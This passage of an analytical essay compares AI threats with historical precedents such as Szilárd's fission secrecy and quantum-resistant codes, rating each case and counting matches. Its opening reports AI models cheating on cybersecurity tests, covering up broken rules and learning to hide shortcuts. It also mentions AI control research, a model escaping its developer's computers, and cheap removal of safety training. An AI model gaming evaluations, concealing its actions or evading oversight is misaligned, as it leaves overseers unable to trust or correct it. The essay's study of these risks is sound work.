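The test results partly support LeCun. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and stronger models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones. Anthropic investigated the worst behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview, which included covering up broken rules. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's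 breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model was trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal.

But a danger can adapt to a precaution without any malice. An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so doctors have to keep changing their drugs even though no bacterium intends this. Training has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever scored well. In Google's run, mentioning a shortcut had come to score worse than taking one quietly, so training taught the model to leave its shortcuts unmentioned, whether or not it wished to hide anything.

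LeCun's objection still matters for deciding what to do. If models adapt only as bacteria do, the precautions they get around will mostly be ones that were part of their training, and developers can protect a test by never training on its results. A system that plans ahead could also get around a precaution it had never met. Researchers at Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit, have worked since 2023 on guarding against this, an approach they call AI control. They borrow the cryptographers' assumption that the opponent is real. They instruct a model to play the opponent and check whether their safeguards still prevent harm. As with HAWK, passing the test shows only that this particular attacker failed.

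The adversary feature is "present" for AI misuse because criminals and hostile governments already have the motive and the means to get around safeguards. It is "partial" for loss of control because models already behave differently in response to tests and penalties, but it is unclear whether any has a lasting motive to defeat the people overseeing it.

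## Can a small community still control the work?

In 1974 every laboratory observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but agreements like that get harder to keep as more groups become able to do the work. Suppose each group has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, whatever the others do. With *n* groups,

chance that all of them keep to it = 0.95ⁿ

If each group independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is 86% for three groups, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty. Real groups also watch one another, so one defection can lead the rest to abandon the agreement. Secrecy is even more fragile, because nobody can unpublish a discovery, whereas a group that breaks a pause can stop work again.

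### Szilárd's patent

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If the number of neutrons doubled at every step, about eighty doublings would reach every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilárd filed a patent in 1934. According to AI Impacts, his amendments that summer described a neutron chain reaction, critical mass, and the potential for explosives. Patents are normally public, so to keep this one secret he needed part of the government to take it over. The War Office turned him down. The Admiralty accepted in February 1936, with the help of a letter from the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. Szilárd had warned the Admiralty of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" and of foreign powers using them.

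Katja Grace, who studied the episode for MIRI, found it unclear whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and concluded that the patent did neither. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of the idea independently in 1934 and mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped start the British bomb programme (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

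### The campaign to withhold fission papers

In 1934 nobody knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium, and he published almost immediately despite his concerns about the Nazi government. Szilárd saw what this might mean and decided to ask Enrico Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, although only two people had done so in the previous six years.

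After a struggle, Szilárd persuaded Fermi to withhold his results. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to do the same and published two papers in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April 1939. The second estimated that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons. The true number is nearer 2.5, but any figure well above one made a chain reaction look possible. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a nuclear project immediately afterwards. Grace concluded that the French publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.

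Szilárd kept pressing for secrecy, with help from Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf. They wrote to scientists and journal editors, and by May 1940 physicists across America knew him as its leading advocate. Fermi withheld his work on using graphite in a reactor, and Louis Turner withheld an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. But in 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The US government later began to block sensitive papers systematically.

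Some of the resistance was self-interested, since Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted to publish their own discoveries. Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he believed the world could make progress only if science was completely open and rose above national disputes.

### What the secrecy achieved

Fermi's graphite result is probably the best candidate for a secret that mattered. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. They never found the mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's paper might have corrected their mistake. Yet Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and according to Ord the countries that could have used it don't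 seem to have noticed.

Grace judged that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. They may not have made much difference, because Germany ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. But Szilárd's fear of a German bomb also led him, with Albert Einstein, to alert President Roosevelt in 1939 that such weapons were feasible, which led to an American uranium committee.

This case rates "partial" for a small controlling community, because the physicists were few enough to write to one another but a single group could undo their agreement. It rates "present" for an adversary, which was plainly Germany, and "present" for the threat mechanism from 1939, when fission supplied the missing step. It rates "partial" for governing laws, because theory still left the size of a bomb very uncertain. In May 1939 Francis Perrin estimated the critical mass at 44 tons, and nine months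 later Peierls and Otto Frisch put it at a pound or two of purified uranium-235. It also rates "partial" for precursors, because physicists could count neutrons in the laboratory but couldn't demonstrate an explosion there.

### How quickly the bomb projects leaked

Governments imposed much stricter secrecy than Szilárd's volunteers did, but their secrets still leaked. Britain's bomb committee reported in July 1941, and by September a Soviet agent, John Cairncross, had sent Moscow a summary. American scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and the Soviet Union learned of its use in bombs from spies in March 1943.

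Secrecy could itself give information away. Soviet scientists guessed that America was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth report, which included a sentence about reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down Hanford's reactor. The second release left the sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line realised it was important.

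Ord concludes from these leaks that AI safety research has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful. Some people have suggested leaving it until just before AI reaches strong general intelligence. But even if a developer were as secure as Los Alamos, Ord would expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work.

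He considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help from communist sympathisers. He thinks this is partly right, but guesses that spying will keep working. Even with leaked ideas, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans, because it had to find uranium and build its own plants. Oak Ridge, where the Americans enriched uranium, had taken 60% of their project's budget. If stolen ideas still take years to put into practice, the leader has more time than the leaks alone suggest, but that extra time is shorter if a thief can take the finished product.

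### Who can train a leading model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models in early December 2026. Including developers within about a year of them brings the total to roughly ten, with xAI and Meta in the United States and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China among them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

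The main barrier is computing power. A common approximation for the first stage of training is

operations needed ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16,000 of them would need roughly ten weeks. At $25,000 each, they would cost $400 million.

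Leading models now cost billions of dollars to train, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). In November 2025, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. If that guess was roughly right, one company spent about as much on a model as the United States spent on the atomic bomb ($30 billion in 2016 prices, according to Ord).

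Few organisations can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. America and Britain tried to control uranium in a similar way, and by the end of the war they held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. This could not work for long because low-grade ore was too common, whereas chip factories are much harder to replace.

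Even so, chip controls can't keep a given level of ability scarce forever. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years. A small group could therefore keep control of the most expensive models while others became able to afford models as capable as its earlier ones.

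### How much time the leaders have

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so his estimate is also a rough measure of how long a leading model's abilities take to become available to everyone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject, but the commentary *America First*, by mtslive, also says Chinese models are only months behind.

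How much a pause in America would achieve depends on whether its rivals are copying. Anthropic says several Chinese developers have tried to extract its models' abilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (reported in eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites this as a reason to expect that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. But Chinese laboratories also do original work, as Joliot-Curie did without Szilárd's notes. As mtslive points out, they invented techniques that American laboratories now rely on, and it is hard to say how much of their progress comes from copying.

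### Who can change or steal one

Modifying an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. By the same formula, retraining Llama 3.1 on ten million fragments of new text would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 1.5 million times fewer than Meta needed to train it. Eight chips could do this in about two hours. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, using one chip and less than $200.

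Nobody knows how many people can do this, but anyone with some programming skill, a few hundred dollars and a downloaded model probably could, and the developer can't take back the copies. Open release also helps research. Many of the experiments on how safety changes with model size used open-weight models because outsiders could retrain them and look inside. According to The AI Daily Brief, essentially every major technology company, though not Anthropic, signed a letter in 2026 urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI.

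A model can also spread through theft. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. In December the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. According to ProtoThema, companies at this level can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states.

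Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its security wasn't sufficient against sophisticated state-backed hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access. Those measures could slow development, so a company in a close race has a reason to put them off.

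Soviet spies obtained designs for the atomic bomb, but their government still had to spend years building factories. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

### Companies that held back in 2026

In early September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI did hold back a product it had planned to sell, but the public waited only weeks for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

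On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That seems right for loss of control, since a model can break out of a company's computers or help build its successor without being released. Internal use does keep the model away from criminals, unless somebody steals it.

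Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It is testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities can be used to help develop more powerful ones.

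Amodei called a six-week delay substantial. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor, a delay that long gives up nearly half its lead, yet six weeks is a very short time to solve a research problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He wants a law that would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

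Critics disagree about what is wrong with this approach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. A small community is easier to restrain, but its members also have more power over everyone outside it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries about this concentration of power. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that the plan does nothing to keep regulators in line, and that established companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

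### The cryptographic findings

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found encryption weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

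Some of the secret was already out by 28 November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had by then told *The Guardian* of well-founded rumours that AI had made a breakthrough in the mathematics behind encryption, as ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* reported. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing and said he couldn't give details. Asked online what was affected, he said to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two common bases for encryption (quoted in Gongora, *Digital security*). Ord considers the mere feasibility of atomic weapons one of the project's most important secrets, because a government that knew they would work could spend heavily without fear of wasting the money. A codebreaker who knows roughly where a weakness lies has a similar advantage.

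*The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appeared to be continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

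They took this argument from Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to fix a weakness, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that codes became strong through decades of open research and attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her company sells encryption products, but recent events support her point about discoveries spreading. The two companies made separate findings, and *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) describes two teams that attacked HAWK using different companies' models and different mathematical methods.

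Her argument is strongest for cryptography because replacements for the weak codes already exist, and an early warning gives people time to switch. It is weaker for a danger with no known defence, because finding it first would help defenders little and others could steal the findings.

### Building and spreading

Control over building the first advanced AI system rates "partial". The few leading companies could probably delay it by agreeing to stop, but other developers are less than a year behind and could continue. Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting chips or by passing laws that bind every leading developer in their countries.

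Control over the spread of such a system would start as "partial" and could suddenly become "absent". While the weights stay on a few companies' computers, those companies can monitor users, withdraw the model and correct its faults. If one developer or a thief publishes the weights, no later agreement among the other developers can undo the release.

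## Which precedent fits which AI threat?

Publishing a model's weights matters more for misuse than for loss of control. A precedent that fits one threat may fit the other badly, so each threat needs its own comparison with the historical cases.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Specified mechanism | Known laws | Adversary | Small community | Precursors | Most disputable rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
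| Atmospheric ignition | Present | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial | Community: America could cancel only its own test |
| Colliders | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Present | Precursors: products of cosmic-ray collisions may move too fast to match |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Precursors: the tests covered only a few viruses |
| Mirror life | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Adversary: no known group is trying to build it |
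| Reactors and aircraft | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Laws: physicists knew the theory but didn't foresee xenon |
| Fission secrecy | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Mechanism: a step was missing until the discovery of fission |
| Quantum-resistant codes | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Laws: nobody can prove the new codes secure |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Adversary: there may be no listeners |

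Colliders and recombinant DNA are the only cases with good precursors. They are also the only ones in which a small community fully controlled the work, and neither involved an adversary. In the two cases with a definite adversary, precursors were only partly informative. Eight cases are too few to show why, but none is a clear example of people successfully learning about an adversary from a safe, small-scale version.

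### Four threats from AI

Misuse here means a biological attack or a cyberattack, so the adversary is "present". The mechanism rates "partial" because testers can try a cyberattack on a practice network, but nobody can test a pandemic. The laws also rate "partial" because researchers can use biology and computer science to predict a good deal about the weapons, but not how much the next model will help an attacker.

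The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, tried to prevent misuse by leaving out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Nielsen thinks someone could almost certainly undo this quickly with further training, and the developers warned that it might be possible. Open-weight models are usually no more than about a year behind the leaders, and anyone can modify them, so a small community rates "absent" for misuse. Precursors rate "partial".

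Loss of control to a misaligned system has its ratings from earlier sections. It is "partial" on everything except governing laws, which are "absent".

People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

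If AI does most of the work, a smaller share of income goes to workers, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. People might grow richer while this happens and not notice how little they still decide. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent any of this.

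People found other work after past automation, but that may not happen with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people, whereas AI may take over the complex ones too. Precursors therefore rate only "partial" for this threat.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. The scenarios' feedback loops all make matters worse, and none leads to strikes, political movements or a backlash that slows AI down. People might also react before the technology arrives, as when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that those who hold out will lose to competitors who don't. But they don't show that this would usually happen, nor does Jedlička show that resistance would usually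 succeed. The mechanism therefore rates "partial", and some sociologists would probably call it "absent".

The governing laws are rated "absent" because no established theory predicts how whole societies would respond. The adversary is rated "partial" because companies can lobby against limits on their business, though nobody has to be plotting against humanity. A small community is rated "absent" because every employer and government makes its own choices about AI.

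The last threat is that AI speeds up the discovery of other dangerous technologies. Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that such technologies exist. Nobody knows whether it is true. If it is, AI that made science ten or a hundred times faster could lead to these technologies much sooner, while society's defences would still improve only as fast as its institutions could act.

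On this view, loss of control is a special case, since a superintelligent AI would itself be a recipe for ruin. Nielsen also compares making AI models safe to trying to make safe matches. People prevent fires mainly by changing what surrounds the match, with better materials, alarms and building codes. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

Recipes for ruin rate "absent" for a specified mechanism, because nobody can list the steps of an undiscovered technology, and "absent" for governing laws, because no theory predicts which of these technologies exist. The adversary is "present", since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. A small community is "absent", because the technologies would by definition be easy to make. Precursors are "partial". Researchers can watch AI speed up discovery in a field such as cryptography,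 but they can't infer from that whether a ruinous discovery is possible in another field.

| AI threat | Specified mechanism | Known laws | Adversary | Small community | Precursors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partial | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial |
| Loss of control | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Gradual loss of influence | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
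| Recipes for ruin | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial |

### Counting agreements

A simple way to find the nearest precedent for a threat is to give each past case one point for every feature on which their ratings match. For example, mirror life matches loss of control on every feature except governing laws, so it gets four points out of five.

Some people think the adversary matters more than the other features, because an opponent can undo whatever those features make possible. They might count the adversary twice, for a maximum of six points. The table shows this double count for loss of control, then repeats it for people who would rate the adversary differently.

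| Case | Adversary "partial", equal weights | "Partial", counted twice | "Present", counted twice | "Absent", counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Colliders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Recombinant DNA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mirror life | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reactors and aircraft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fission secrecy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Quantum-resistant codes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
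| Messages to extraterrestrials | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

While the adversary is rated "partial", doubling the weight changes nothing, and mirror life and messages to extraterrestrials still tie for first place. Changing the rating matters much more. For someone who is sure that a misaligned AI would work against its overseers, the nearest case is fission secrecy. For someone who thinks, like Yann LeCun, that machines have no such drive, the nearest cases are reactors and aircraft, which is roughly the comparison LeCun makes. So people who disagree about which precedent fits loss of control may be disagreeing about whether AI is an adversary, and studying the precedents further won't settle that.

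The same count gives these results for all four threats, and doubling the weight on the adversary leaves each of them unchanged.

| AI threat | Nearest precedent | Points out of 5 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Quantum-resistant codes | 4 | Mechanism: cryptographers had every step of the attack on paper |
| Loss of control | Mirror life, tied with messages to extraterrestrials | 4 | Laws for mirror life, precursors for the messages |
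| Gradual loss of influence | The same two | 3 | Community for both, plus laws for mirror life and precursors for the messages |
| Recipes for ruin | Quantum-resistant codes | 3 | Mechanism and laws: nobody knows what to defend against |

The result for misuse depends on who has the dangerous ability. If only the newest models have it, and a few companies keep their weights secure, the community rating rises to "partial". Fission secrecy, mirror life and reactors then tie with four points each, and counting the adversary rating twice puts fission secrecy ahead. That fits, because Szilárd tried to keep knowledge within a small group. Cryptographers assume that their opponents will get the machine and prepare for it, so a company might need to follow Szilárd's example for a few months and the cryptographers' after that.

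None of the eight cases fits gradual loss of influence well. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks but to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work and the economy. The Industrial Revolution is probably a closer match for this threat than any case in the table, but nobody prepared for it in advance, so it isn't a precedent for early safety work.

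Exact counts also hide differences between two "partial" ratings. In the historical table, 21 of the 40 ratings are "partial", including all of those for mirror life, so mirror life tends to match any threat that people only partly understand. Its "partial" rating for an adversary means that a malicious group might one day remove the safeguards, whereas the same rating for loss of control means that the AI itself might defeat them. Among the precedents, only messages to extraterrestrials involve a feared thing that could make its own plans, and that is also the case where people can learn least by experiment.

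### RAND's comparison

The answer also depends on which features we compare. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The comparison uses four features: whether the technology creates security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, how hard it is for newcomers to compete, and whether governments can control some physical part of it.

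Vermeer also matches kinds of AI to precedents. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit it. If the risks are small, private groups could set the standards, as they do for the internet. For the hardest case, AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering, in which researchers agreed on shared rules, and warns against that of encryption.

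This warning does not contradict the match between misuse and quantum-resistant codes, because the two histories are different. Until the late 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. Determined foreign users got it anyway, American software companies lost business, and engineers deliberately built weak codes into some products to satisfy the rules. Researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023. The export rules were meant to stop a tool from spreading, whereas the designers of quantum-resistant codes are strengthening the target of an attack. Strengthening targets looks more promising for AI that anyone can run, although it is harder to protect human bodies this way than to replace vulnerable codes.

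Genetic engineering also shows that a case's profile can change. Every laboratory observed the 1974 moratorium. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, even though other scientists had called for a halt to such work and Chinese rules forbade it. Vermeer attributes the moratorium's success partly to a small community that agreed on the risks and had a narrow technical question to settle. By 2018, the field involved many more people and more money, and its members disagreed on ethical questions.

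### Does rating similarity improve forecasts?

There is some experimental evidence that systematically comparing a situation with similar past cases improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gave experts short descriptions of eight real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim and a hostile takeover, and asked how each would end. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Others listed similar past disputes, rated how similar each one was, and noted how it had ended. Predicting the outcome of the case they rated most similar was right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest.

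Green and Armstrong think that people tend to stop at the first analogy that supports their view. They cite American officials who justified approving an oil refinery in Maine by comparing the site with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics noted that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Listing several past cases and rating them is better than relying on a favourite. But more than half of the forecasts made this way were still wrong, even though they covered common events such as disputes over pay or takeovers. By contrast, nobody has direct experience of losing control to a more capable AI.

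### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Freitas-Groff tried to estimate a probability from comparisons of this kind. He collected groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and looked at how often the events in each group had ended in catastrophe. The resulting chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the groups.

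| Group of past events | Average implied risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Extinctions after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% |

Even within one group of precedents, the estimated risk depends on which cases are included. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread around the world. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the risk to other species is 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives about 6%, and averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

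The figure for earlier inventions has a similar problem. Since no invention has yet wiped out humanity, the estimate depends on a starting assumption and on how many inventions seemed threatening. With the assumption Freitas-Groff used, and *n* inventions that people survived,

estimated chance for the next one = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Seven threatening inventions give about 6%, and 81 give 0.6%. Someone has to decide whether dynamite belongs on the list.

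The choice of average also changes the result. An ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. A geometric average, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 0.1%. Across all the groups, the ordinary average was 3.75% and the geometric average was about 0.03%.

Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and acknowledged the usual complaint that each side picks the comparison group that suits it. He argued that people can at least see which comparison a high or low risk estimate relies on. For example, anyone who expects AI to treat people as people treated mammoths will get a high estimate. This helps explain disagreements, but it doesn't measure the risk. Counting agreements between profiles has the same limit.

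The results were also more worrying for a less extreme outcome, in which AI ends up controlling part of humanity's resources. The estimated share ranged from 5% to 60%, well above the estimates for extinction. If these comparisons are informative, humanity's gradual loss of influence deserves at least as much attention as sudden extinction.

### Comparisons without a close match

All these methods assume that the more a precedent resembles AI, the more useful it is. Hatz found that many of the 43 works in the review of nuclear comparisons used the comparison in ways that didn't require a close resemblance.

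During the Cold War, each superpower expected that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction. One group of writers adapted this idea to AI, proposing that rival states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Other writers drew a warning from 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve America's lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage might fail for the same reason. The 1946 plan has also helped people imagine bold policies, because international ownership of a technology is harder to dismiss as absurd when governments once discussed it seriously.

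Borrowed concepts and bold proposals don't require much similarity between the past case and AI, because people can test them on their own merits. Warnings require more similarity than Hatz suggests. For example, the failure of 1946 is a reason for caution about AI only if today's rivals would see a treaty as the Soviet Union did. Hatz does accept that there is only one nuclear history to learn from, and suggests that AI may change so fast that the best comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.

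In February 2026, experts from government, industry and universities were already meeting in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### Which cases people remember

The historical cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose scientists made 100 early attempts to prevent a disaster, of which 20 worked and 80 failed. If historians wrote about half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, readers would find ten successes and four failures, and would conclude that such efforts work 71% of the time instead of 20%.

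MIRI's studies of Szilárd and Asilomar each began as a check on a story that people already cited as a success. Szilárd's secrecy turned out to have uncertain effects, and MIRI calls the dangers discussed at Asilomar "effectively nonexistent". People can also be generous in deciding what counts as foresight. AI Impacts considers H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war a moderately good example of an early warning, although the bombs in it burn indefinitely, unlike real ones. Readers remember the book because atomic bombs were later built, while novels about weapons that nobody ever built don't appear on lists of early warnings.

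Many failures are missing for a different reason. Nielsen mentions asbestos, leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Their inventors meant well, critics had little influence, and millions of people suffered. None is among the eight cases, because the list includes only dangers that somebody took seriously in advance. The list is therefore better evidence of what happens when people prepare than of how often they do.

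Critics of precaution have made selective lists too. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases in which someone said regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. After checking the evidence, they accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

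The number is so low partly because their strict definition excludes any alarm that didn't lead to regulation and any case without strong evidence that the danger was unreal. The rules for recombinant DNA might well meet this definition, since regulators acted and later evidence was reassuring. A false alarm can also do harm, as when the response to swine flu caused some deaths. Still, the study is a useful check on the belief that most early warnings turn out to be mistaken.

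Dangers that could kill everyone distort the record further, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out for colliders. If three experiments had each carried a 10% chance of ending the world, people would have had a 73% chance of surviving all three, and any surviving historian would have counted three successes. The physics, which anyone can still check, is better evidence that Trinity and the colliders were safe than the fact that we survived them.

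Failures that cause smaller disasters leave records. Scientists in the American nuclear weapons programme correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but scientists in the same programme badly misjudged the fallout at Bikini. Citing only the first forecast exaggerates what experts can foresee. A fairer sample would include every forecast of a certain kind, such as all the safety predictions made before American nuclear tests, selected without first checking which were correct.
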